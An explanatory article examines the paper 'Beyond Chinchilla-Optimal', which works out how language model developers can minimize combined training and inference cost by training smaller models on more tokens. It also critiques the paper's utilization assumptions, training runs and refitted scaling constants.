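# "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal": choosing model size and training data when the cost of use is counted

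## Background: the Chinchilla rule and the cost it left out

In the 2023 paper *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle asked which language model costs the least in total to train and run, if the developer knows how good the model must be and how heavily people will use it. They concluded that the developer should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla scaling law prescribes. The more use the developer expects, the smaller the model should be. Both worked at MosaicML, a language model developer owned by the data company Databricks.

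### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The number of parameters, written N, is the model's size.

Developers set the parameters by pretraining. They run the model over a huge body of text, compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters to make that token more probable. The number of training tokens, written D, is the second quantity a developer has to choose. Training reduces the pretraining loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. An average loss of 1.94 over a text corresponds to a probability of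 about 14 percent for the correct token (as a geometric mean). Loss is only a proxy for what users want from a model, but it is predictable because it changes smoothly with model size and data.

Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Passing a token forward through a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6 per parameter for each token, because the computer must also work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, takes about 2N FLOPs for every token the model reads or writes.

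### The Chinchilla law

With a fixed amount of training compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, gave the first influential advice on this tradeoff. It recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and ending training long before the loss stopped falling. Under its rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The industry also favored size over data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

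Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reopened the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 training runs on models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They also found a flaw in the earlier experiments. Developers make the updates to a model's parameters smaller over the course of a run, and the loss is lowest when this schedule matches the run's length. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for that length, and this error helped lead the team to favor larger models.

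Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best trade in three ways. They trained models of various sizes for four different durations each, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, spent each one on models of many sizes, and found a valley in the loss every time: models that were too small or too large for the budget did worse than one in between. Finally they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

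L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because both exponents are well below 1, doubling the model size removes only about 21 percent of the size penalty, and doubling the training text removes only about 18 percent of the data penalty.

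In the formula, Gopher's 280 billion parameters give a size penalty of 0.05, and its 300 billion training tokens give a data penalty of 0.25. A model a quarter as large, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, needs roughly the same compute and has penalties of 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, which they named Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0.

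### Twenty tokens per parameter

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's results imply that the best ratio hardly changes with scale. By the first of its three methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on about 205 billion, and one the size of GPT-3 on 3.7 trillion. Sardana, Portes and Doubov wrote in *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?* (2024) that a ratio of 20 "quickly became the industry standard".

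However, the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter does not quite agree with the fitted formula, and Sardana and Frankle built on the formula. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula puts the best model at 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024), the expanded version of the paper, also uses baseline "Chinchilla" models with higher ratios than the rule of thumb. The 1-billion-parameter model gets 27 tokens per parameter, and the 70-billion-parameter model gets 61. Anyone who reads "Chinchilla-optimal" in the paper as "20 to 1" will misjudge how far the recommended models depart from the baseline.

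Later work suggests that the published constants were wrong but the rule of thumb was about right. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and three co-authors refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the DeepMind paper and found a range of optimal ratios that includes 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI, the research group behind the replication, gives the constants in its summary, also titled *Chinchilla Scaling*, as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the best model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested different ways of calculating the parameter counts used in the fit from the models' dimensions, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20 with each.

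### The cost outside the law

The rule holds up well as an answer to Hoffmann and colleagues' question of how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for that purpose.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOPs, so halving one and doubling the other leaves training compute unchanged. Serving the model takes 2N FLOPs per token, however long it was trained. Extra training data therefore adds compute only once, while extra parameters add it again with every request. Because a rule that counts only training compute ignores this difference, it leads to a larger model than the developer would choose if serving were also counted.

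A token takes three times as much compute in training as in inference, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or a little over a year's use at 10 billion tokens a day. Sardana and colleagues cite popular models with demand of billions of tokens a day by 2022.

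Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a smaller model is cheaper to run, and DeepMind (2022), announcing the result, advertised that Chinchilla had taken the same training compute as Gopher and cost substantially less to use. But this saving was a by-product of correcting an error about training. The calculation did not include expected use, so it would have given the same model size even for a developer with a hundred million users. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, developers kept minimizing training compute until March 2023, when the boom that followed ChatGPT brought far more inference demand than they had probably expected.

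### What others had worked out by 2023

Researchers at Meta were the first to act publicly on the omission. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (February 2023) wrote that the Chinchilla objective "disregards the *inference* budget", and that for a given level of performance the preferred model is the one that runs fastest, even if a larger one would be cheaper to train. They observed that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, although the Chinchilla rule would have given a 10-billion-parameter model only 200 billion. The table compares two of their models with the older ones; its last column is 2N.

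| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOPs per token served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 350 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 560 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 140 billion |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 130 billion |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 13 billion |

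Touvron and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. Newer architecture and different data probably account for part of that, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer training. Touvron and colleagues gave a reason for going below the Chinchilla size, but they chose their model sizes without calculating how small a model ought to be.

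Later that year, Harm de Vries used the Chinchilla formula to compute how much extra training a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. A model three quarters of the training-optimal size needs about 3 percent more training compute, one half the size needs about 20 percent more, and one a quarter of the size needs nearly three times as much. These proportions are the same at every compute budget. The first figure is the main argument for overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than the training-optimal amount for its size: 3 percent more training compute reduces the compute for every token served afterward by 25 percent. De Vries also suspected that, below some critical size, extra training could not in practice make up for having a smaller model. He did not work out how much inference would be needed for a given reduction in size to save compute overall.

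In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, published by Epoch AI in July, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, including overtraining. They estimated that overtraining could cut inference compute by one order of magnitude in exchange for about two orders of magnitude more training compute. The published Chinchilla constants give a similar result, with a hundredfold increase in training compute yielding a model about eight times smaller. At this extreme, each further reduction in size requires a very large increase in training compute. Sardana and colleagues note, however, that the report showed how the optimum shifts for only one particular number of inferences.

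The argument also circulated outside research papers. A forum post, *Large language models aren't trained enough*, relays Finbarr Timbers's point that developers spread the cost of training over all later use, so the right amount of training depends on how much use they expect. The post drew the objection that nobody who cares about inference cares how large the raw trained model is, since a developer can train a large model and then shrink it by deleting parameters or by training a small model to imitate it. This objection weakens any claim that overtraining is the cheapest way to get a model that is cheap to run. Sardana and Frankle do not answer it, because their calculation uses the same parameter count N for training and serving.

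"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives a more general method. For a given target loss and expected number of tokens served, it finds the model size and amount of training text that minimize the total compute for training and use. With demand set to zero, it gives the Chinchilla optimum. A second version minimizes dollars instead of FLOPs, which matters because chips do far less useful arithmetic per hour when they generate text than when they train.

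### Three versions of the paper

Sardana and Frankle presented the work in December 2023 at a workshop on efficient language processing at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and posted it as a preprint on December 31. This version contains only calculations, which assume that the Chinchilla formula holds even at ratios of tokens to parameters far above any that Hoffmann and colleagues had tried.

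Jacob Portes and Sasha Doubov joined them for the version in the proceedings of the July 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds 47 training runs and refits the constants of the Chinchilla law to the results. The models in these runs have 150 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The authors posted a revised preprint in April 2025.

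## The calculation: the cheapest model for a given quality and demand

Sardana and colleagues reversed Hoffmann and colleagues' problem by fixing the loss and looking for the lowest total compute. They argue that this is closer to how companies work, since a company can release a model only once it meets quality targets, and after that what matters is the model's cost.

### The condition for the cheapest model

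Let D_tr be the number of training tokens and D_inf the inference demand, meaning all the tokens, read and written, that the model processes for users over its lifetime. The developer chooses N and D_tr to minimize

6·N·D_tr + 2·N·D_inf

while the Chinchilla formula keeps the loss at the target. The 6 and the 2 are the FLOPs per parameter for each training token and each served token.

Suppose the developer makes the model 1 percent smaller. Both terms contain N, so total compute falls by 1 percent, and the loss rises by 0.01·αA/N^α. More training text can bring the loss back down. Each 1 percent added to D_tr lowers the loss by 0.01·βB/D_tr^β, and it adds 1 percent to the training compute only. At the cheapest combination the developer can no longer gain by trading one for the other, which means that

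αA/N^α = (βB/D_tr^β) · (1 + D_inf/(3·D_tr))

The last bracket is total compute divided by training compute. With no users, it equals 1, and the condition describes the training-optimal model. Each served token counts as a third of a training token. As demand grows, the right-hand side grows, and only a smaller model trained on more text can satisfy the condition at the same loss.

In general, no formula gives N and D_tr directly from the target loss and the demand. Eliminating N leaves an equation that contains D_tr to the powers −0.283 and −1.283. Without inference, the second term disappears and the equation can be solved directly. When inference is included, algebra works only for special values of β, such as 1/2, which would give a cubic equation. Sardana and colleagues therefore solve the equation numerically with Newton's method, which uses the function's slope to improve a first guess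 step by step until the answer is as precise as needed.

The reverse problem, finding the demand at which a given model is the cheapest of its quality, can be solved explicitly by rearranging the condition. For Meta's LLaMA-7B, that demand is about 1.4 trillion tokens.

### A worked example

Sardana and colleagues use DeepMind's published constants, but with slightly more precise exponents, α = 0.336 and β = 0.283.

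A developer might want the quality of a training-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expect to serve 2 trillion tokens. With these constants, that model needs 577 billion training tokens. Its size penalty is 0.162 and its data penalty is 0.193, so its predicted loss is 2.045. A model with 7 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.200, so it needs a data penalty of 0.155 to reach the same loss. That takes 1.24 trillion training tokens, a little over twice as many.

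| | 13 billion parameters, 577 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 1.24 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Compute to serve 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model saves 17 percent of the total. It takes 0.7 × 10²² more FLOPs to train but 12 billion fewer per token served, so it breaks even after serving about 0.59 trillion tokens. The exact optimum for this demand is 6.98 billion parameters.

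The baseline has 44 tokens per parameter because it comes from the fitted formula. The 7-billion-parameter model has 177, which is four times its baseline. The multiple would be nine if the baseline came from the rule of thumb instead.

How much a developer can save depends on demand relative to the training data. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter baseline with 276 billion training tokens, and a demand of 200 billion tokens, the best model has 5.4 billion parameters and saves only 2.6 percent. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter baseline and a demand of 10 trillion tokens, the best has 13.6 billion parameters, trains on 2.84 times the data, and saves 28 percent. (In the appendix table of these results, one model has "6.33M" parameters. The FLOPs in the same row show that it should be 633 million.)

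### From FLOPs to dollars

A developer pays for chip time, and a FLOP costs much more when the chip spends most of its time waiting. The second version of the calculation therefore minimizes

6·N·D_tr·C_tr/U_tr + 2·N·C_inf·(D_inp/U_inp + D_out/U_out)

C_tr and C_inf are the prices of one FLOP on the training and inference chips at full speed. D_inp and D_out are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes for users. Each U is a model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the job uses. At 1 percent utilization, the same arithmetic takes a hundred times as long and costs a hundred times as much as at full speed.

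Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50 percent utilization in training and in reading prompts, and at 1 percent in generating text. Training uses Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, rented at $1.50 an hour, and serving uses the 40-gigabyte version at $1.10. They convert the parameters to 8-bit integers before serving, which doubles the chip's peak speed. An average request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, as in LMSYS-Chat, a dataset of a million real chatbot conversations.

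With these inputs, a prompt token costs about an eighth as much as a training token, and a generated token about six times as much as a training token. The average served token costs as much as 4.6 training tokens. In the FLOP version it counted as a third of a training token, so the same demand now counts about 14 times as much in favour of a small model.

The cheapest model that matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter baseline and serves 1.5 billion requests has 16 billion parameters and is trained on 3.35 trillion tokens. It costs 17 percent less than the baseline. With 2 trillion tokens of demand, a 70-billion-parameter baseline uses only 1.3 percent more FLOPs than the compute-optimal model but costs 36 percent more than the cost-optimal one. Sardana and colleagues attribute this gap to the fiftyfold difference in utilization between training and generation.

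The dollar totals in the paper's cost table are approximate. The stated prices give totals about 10 percent higher, but the percentage savings change by only one to three points.

### Is 1 percent utilization realistic?

The paper takes its figure of 1 percent utilization from *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), which measured how efficiently Google's PaLM models ran on the company's own chips. The main results there are much higher. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM generated text at 14 percent utilization when configured for fast replies and at 33 percent when configured for throughput. The 62-billion-parameter version reached 8 and 37 percent. Values near 1 percent appear only in an appendix, for batches of at most four requests. Sardana and colleagues write that utilization "can be as low as" about 1 percent, but they use this value in settings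 meant to represent a typical deployment.

Batch size matters so much because a chip has to load all the model's parameters from memory to generate one token, but can use each parameter for every request in the batch before loading the next. Nvidia's H100 can do about 214 FLOPs in the time it takes to load one byte, according to Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and requires two FLOPs per request. A single request therefore uses about half a percent of the chip's arithmetic speed, and keeping the chip fully busy would take some 200 simultaneous requests, without counting the memory traffic for stored conversations. The H100 also multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and Siavashi and colleagues found that batches of one to eight requests fill only 1.6 to 12.5 percent of each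 block. Prompts avoid this problem because the model can process all their tokens in parallel.

Large services batch heavily. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports running DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s and generating 22,282 tokens per second on each server of eight chips. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so utilization was about 10 percent of the chips' 8-bit peak. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares several deployments of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture, on Huawei and Nvidia chips. Their throughputs work out to between 7 and 10 percent utilization, with DeepSeek's own published figure at the bottom of the range. For generation on the A100, the chip in Sardana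 and colleagues' cost model, *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) uses a planning value of 18 percent, derived from published benchmarks.

Utilization falls sharply when users need fast replies. On the Huawei system, tightening the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token cut the batch from 96 requests to 8 and the output of each chip from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second, leaving utilization below 3 percent. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip when every user must receive 50 tokens per second, against 1,376 in the best configuration measured. A drop that large would take a service from 10 percent utilization to below 1 percent. Sardana and colleagues' figure therefore suits a service with few simultaneous users or very strict speed requirements. For a large service that tolerates ordinary delays, 10 percent is a better guess.

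This changes the results a great deal. At 10 percent, generating a token costs as much as training on about 0.6 tokens, instead of 6. The table repeats the savings that Sardana and colleagues calculated at 1 percent and adds the savings at 10 percent with the same prices and requests. The third row of their table lists "430B" parameters, which should be 4.30 billion.

| Baseline parameters | Requests | Cheapest model at 1% utilization | Saving at 1% | Saving at 10% |
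|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 175 million | 327 million parameters, 152 billion tokens | 50% | 14% |
| 7 billion | 702 million | 2.90 billion parameters, 929 billion tokens | 34% | 5% |
| 13 billion | 3.51 billion | 4.30 billion parameters, 3.1 trillion tokens | 49% | 13% |
| 30 billion | 17.5 billion | 8.58 billion parameters, 12.1 trillion tokens | 58% | 22% |
| 70 billion | 35.1 billion | 21.5 billion parameters, 27 trillion tokens | 54% | 17% |

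The recommended models also become larger. In the 13-billion row, the cheapest model at 10 percent has about 7.5 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter baseline, which cost 36 percent too much at 2 trillion tokens, now costs only about 2.5 percent too much.

Two other inputs tilt the paper's calculation towards small models. Training can fall short of the 50 percent utilization that the paper assumes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady pretraining on recent Nvidia chips, and 18 percent once restarts are included. At 21 percent, training costs more than twice what the paper assumes. The mix of tokens can also differ from the paper's assumption of three tokens written for each one read. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), DeepSeek's service read 608 billion tokens in one day and wrote 168 billion. It had 342 billion of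 the input tokens in a cache, which spared it most of the work of processing them again. At the paper's prices and 10 percent utilization, an average token in that traffic costs about 0.17 times as much as a training token, less than the third that the simple FLOP version assumes.

The same figures show that the paper's demand examples are modest. DeepSeek's service would process 2 trillion tokens in under three days. At that volume, a much smaller model saves money even if each served token is cheap, so correcting the utilization weakens the paper's dollar figures much more than its general advice.

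### The other assumptions

The developer has to choose the model's size before knowing the demand, but total compute changes slowly around the optimum, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of five is tolerable. Suppose the developer in the worked example trains the 7-billion-parameter model, expecting 2 trillion tokens of demand. If 10 trillion arrive, the model uses 16 percent more compute than the ideal one, which would have had about 4.5 billion parameters, but still 37 percent less than the 13-billion-parameter baseline. If only 0.4 trillion arrive, it uses 7 percent more than the ideal model for that demand.

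The supply of training text is a harder constraint. The formula assumes that every training token is new text of the same quality, however many the developer needs. The model in the worked example needs 1.24 trillion tokens, which is not much of a problem. The model in the last row of the cost table has 21.5 billion parameters and needs 27 trillion tokens, or more than 1,200 per parameter. A developer who cannot find that much good text has to build a larger model than the formula gives.

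Sardana and colleagues also assume that demand depends only on a model's quality. They concede in the 2023 version that a smaller model may attract more use because it answers faster, which would strengthen the case for small models. Their calculation sets no limit on response time. Such a limit requires smaller batches, which make each generated token more expensive and so favor a smaller model too.

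Assuming that utilization does not depend on model size may have the opposite effect. Pope and colleagues found that larger models mostly reach higher utilization, because chips handle large matrix multiplications more efficiently. In a starker case, *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that on a single H100, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 3.28 percent utilization, while two other models reached almost 10 percent. If a developer halves a model's size and utilization also drops, the cost per token falls by less than half. The effect is probably small for large models in large batches. At batch sizes above about 512, Pope and colleagues found costs proportional to the number of parameters, and their 62-billion-parameter model even had slightly higher utilization than the 540-billion-parameter one.

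Finally, 6N and 2N leave out part of the arithmetic in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the missing training term as 12 times the product of the number of layers, the model's width and the text's length. For the largest model that Sardana and colleagues trained, with 6.05 billion parameters, this term adds about 18 percent to 6N at 4,096 tokens and is larger than 6N at 32,000. Requests in "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" average 285 tokens, so the omission hardly affects the paper's examples, but it would matter for a service that works with long documents.

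## Training runs: does the formula hold at thousands of tokens per parameter?

Some of the recommended models are trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all of theirs on fewer than about 100. The formula predicts some improvement however long training goes on. To find out whether real models keep improving, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models for the 2024 version of the paper.

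### The 47 runs

All 47 models use the architecture of MPT, MosaicML's family of language models. The training data was general web text and code, and no run repeated any of it.

| Parameters | Runs | Highest tokens per parameter | Training tokens at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12 | 10,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 367 million | 10 | 1,000 | 367 billion |
| 749 million | 9 | 500 | 375 billion |
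| 1.26 billion | 8 | 250 | 315 billion |
| 2.46 billion | 7 | 500 | 1.2 trillion |
| 6.05 billion | 1 | 20 | 121 billion |

There is little evidence at the highest ratios. Only 13 runs went past 100 tokens per parameter. Of those, four went past 500 and two went past 1,000, both with the smallest model. The 6-billion-parameter model had a single run, at the conventional ratio of 20, so it provides no evidence about overtraining. Sardana and colleagues attribute these gaps to limited computing resources.

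The longest run also used a larger batch size than the other runs of that model, 960 sequences per update instead of 160, because of what the paper calls compute issues. That difference alone could have changed the final loss. In every run, the updates started small and grew until the model had trained on three tokens per parameter. This warm-up took up 30 percent of the shortest runs and almost none of the longest, which may have made short training look slightly worse than it is.

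### What happened to the loss

The loss kept falling at every model size, and the 151-million-parameter model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. Each further reduction took much more text than the last. Sardana and colleagues measured loss on the last ten batches of training, which the models had not seen before, so it should be close to the loss on separate test data.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" also scored each model on nearly thirty benchmark tasks, covering world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, language understanding and symbolic problems. The average score, adjusted for guessing, rose with longer training and closely tracked the fall in loss. At lower losses, the same reduction in loss brought a larger gain in accuracy. Results within single categories were noisier, and all the models scored close to zero on symbolic problems, which include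 mathematics. The runs therefore support loss as a proxy for average benchmark performance, but not for mathematical ability.

Sardana and colleagues also grouped the runs by tokens per parameter and plotted loss against training compute on logarithmic scales. The trend lines were nearly parallel from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, so the researchers concluded that models learn with similar efficiency at ordinary and extreme ratios.

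Each line connects models of different sizes at the same ratio, so its slope shows what a developer gains by increasing model size and training text together, not what a given small model gains from more text. Parallel lines can also lie at different heights, so one ratio may give a higher loss than another at every level of compute.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, found the same pattern and explained it. If α and β are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes

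L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

where M is the number of tokens per parameter, C is training compute, η is half of α, and a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. The slope depends only on η, while M sets the height of the line. With α = 0.35 and an optimal ratio of 20, the part of the loss above E is 16 percent higher at 500 tokens per parameter than at 20 for the same compute. Closing that gap takes about 2.4 times as much compute.

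Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three datasets, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. (Sardana and colleagues describe these models as having 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, but only nine of them are that large.) They used five small runs, one of them at 320 tokens per parameter, to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was accurate to within 0.7 percent, though the larger run took 300 times as much compute as the small ones. They also predicted the larger model's average error rate on 17 benchmark tasks to within 3.6 percent. Predictions for single tasks were much worse, with one off by 82 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

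This is stronger evidence that the loss of overtrained models is predictable, because the test run was not part of the fit. But when a developer fixes the loss and solves for the amount of text, a 0.7 percent error in the loss becomes a much larger error in the text. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the worked example, if the loss is 0.7 percent too high, the formula requires about 40 percent more training text. If it is 2 percent too high, the formula requires three times as much text.

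### Is there a smallest workable model?

Harm de Vries put the critical size, below which extra training no longer makes up for missing parameters, at about 30 percent of the training-optimal size. At that size, the formula requires roughly twice the training compute. He treated it more as a region of diminishing returns than as a sharp threshold. Sardana and colleagues describe it as a size below which no number of tokens is enough. They found no evidence for it, since loss did not level off in any of their runs, but they say behavior might change beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.

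However, the Chinchilla formula itself contains a hard floor. With unlimited training text, the data penalty B/D^β shrinks to nothing, but the size penalty A/N^α remains. A smaller model can reach the target loss only if its size penalty alone is below the sum of both penalties in the training-optimal model. In that model, the data penalty is α/β times the size penalty. The smallest possible model is therefore

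(1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

times the training-optimal size. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues use, this is about 10 percent. To match the 13-billion-parameter baseline from the worked example, a model must have more than 1.3 billion parameters. The cost rises steeply well before that point:

| Parameters | Share of baseline size | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to baseline |
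|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 100% | 577 billion | 44 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 54% | 1.24 trillion | 177 | 1.2 |
| 3.9 billion | 30% | 4.0 trillion | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 2.6 billion | 20% | 15 trillion | 5,900 | 5.3 |
| 1.95 billion | 15% | 78 trillion | 40,000 | 20 |
| 1.3 billion | 10% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

According to the formula, a model of fixed size keeps improving with more data, but its loss never falls below E + A/N^α, which may be above the target. Falling loss in small models does not refute this floor. The 151-million-parameter model could improve all the way to 10,000 tokens per parameter and still be unable to match a model with 2 billion parameters. A test of the floor has to compare a small, overtrained model with a much larger one near its training optimum.

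### Refitting the constants

Sardana and colleagues then fitted the formula to their own results, using Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure. They began with the runs at up to 100 tokens per parameter and added the longer ones in stages. The fit to the short runs gave α = 0.08, β = 0.13, A = 7.199, B = 25.97 and E = 0.17. With all the runs, the constants were α = 0.18, β = 0.24, A = 33.66, B = 138.9 and E = 1.45. The predicted curves became flatter as the longer runs were added.

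For the 2.46-billion-parameter model, both fits predict a loss of about 2.5 at 20 tokens per parameter. At 500, the fit to the short runs predicts 2.14 and the fit to all runs predicts 2.31, so the first predicts a reduction in loss about 80 percent larger from the same additional text. Sardana and colleagues conclude that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the value of very long training. They also report that none of the curves describes the long runs of the 151-million-parameter model well, which makes the refit less reliable where the data are most extreme. They suspect that the formula is not flexible enough to cover both small and large models.

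The paper's recommendations still rest on DeepMind's constants, and using the refit instead changes the results substantially. Under the refit, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2.4 trillion training tokens to match a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 577 billion, compared with 1.24 trillion under DeepMind's constants. The smaller model then breaks even after serving about 4.5 trillion tokens, rather than 0.59 trillion. At the example's demand of 2 trillion tokens, it would use 31 percent more total compute than the larger model, whereas the paper's estimate is a 17 percent saving. The refit figures use exponents given to only two decimals, and this rounding alone means the break-even point could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 trillion tokens, still well above the original 0.59 trillion.

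Most of this change comes from the size term, although the paper presents the refit as a finding about data. Going from 13 to 7 billion parameters raises the size penalty by 0.038 with DeepMind's constants and by 0.060 with the new ones. Replacing only the size term moves the break-even point to 3.8 trillion served tokens, while replacing only the data term moves it to 0.9 trillion. The runs give little support for the size term at this scale because the largest model with more than one run has 2.46 billion parameters.

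There is also good reason to doubt the refit, because it gives an implausible training-optimal ratio of only about 4 tokens per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepMind's experiments and their replication point to about 20. By the refit's standard, the 13-billion-parameter baseline is already heavily overtrained, because the training-optimal model of the same quality would have 43 billion parameters and 115 billion training tokens. With 2 trillion served tokens, the model that needs the least total compute is still smaller, at just under 12 billion parameters, and uses less than half as much compute as the 43-billion-parameter model.

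In the paper's formula, more demand makes a smaller model trained on more text the cheaper way to reach a given loss, for any positive constants A, B, α and β. The size of the reduction and the resulting savings depend heavily on those constants.

The refit also allows a better test of the critical size than the absence of a plateau. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.65 for the 367-million-parameter model at 1,000 tokens per parameter, and 2.67 for the 1.26-billion-parameter model at 20. Rounding makes these losses too close to rank, but a model about 30 percent as large can apparently match the larger one with roughly four times the training compute.

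### Why the constants are so hard to pin down

*Chinchilla Scaling* traces the errors in DeepMind's constants to published exponents that were rounded too coarsely and a program that stopped searching before it found the best fit. Sardana and colleagues avoided the worst of the rounding by using more precise exponents, but their constants still come from the unfinished search.

With the corrected constants, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 1.8 trillion training tokens to match the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 577 billion, and it breaks even after serving 2.5 trillion. Much of the shift again comes from the baseline, because 577 billion tokens is no longer training-optimal for the larger model. If the larger model trains on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, the smaller one needs 577 billion and breaks even after serving 0.33 trillion.

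The corrected constants are also uncertain. The estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, the data are consistent with optimal ratios anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. That fit used 240 runs, five times as many as Sardana and colleagues had, and they acknowledge that their small number of runs is a weakness.

The choice of runs matters as well as their number. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when every model in a study has the same ratio. Size and data then grow in proportion, and because α and β are nearly equal, the two penalties shrink at nearly the same rate. The runs determine the sum of the penalties but not how much each contributes. Many different sets of constants fit such runs equally well but give different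 predictions at any other ratio, including the higher ratios that a developer planning to overtrain needs to predict.

Using models of 5 to 77 million parameters, Kricheli and colleagues compared fits from runs at 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 with fits from a grid that varied size and data independently. The grid fits predicted held-out runs better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. The advantage was much less clear in a preliminary experiment at ratios of 10 to 15, where the grid fits did better in 19 of 30 comparisons.

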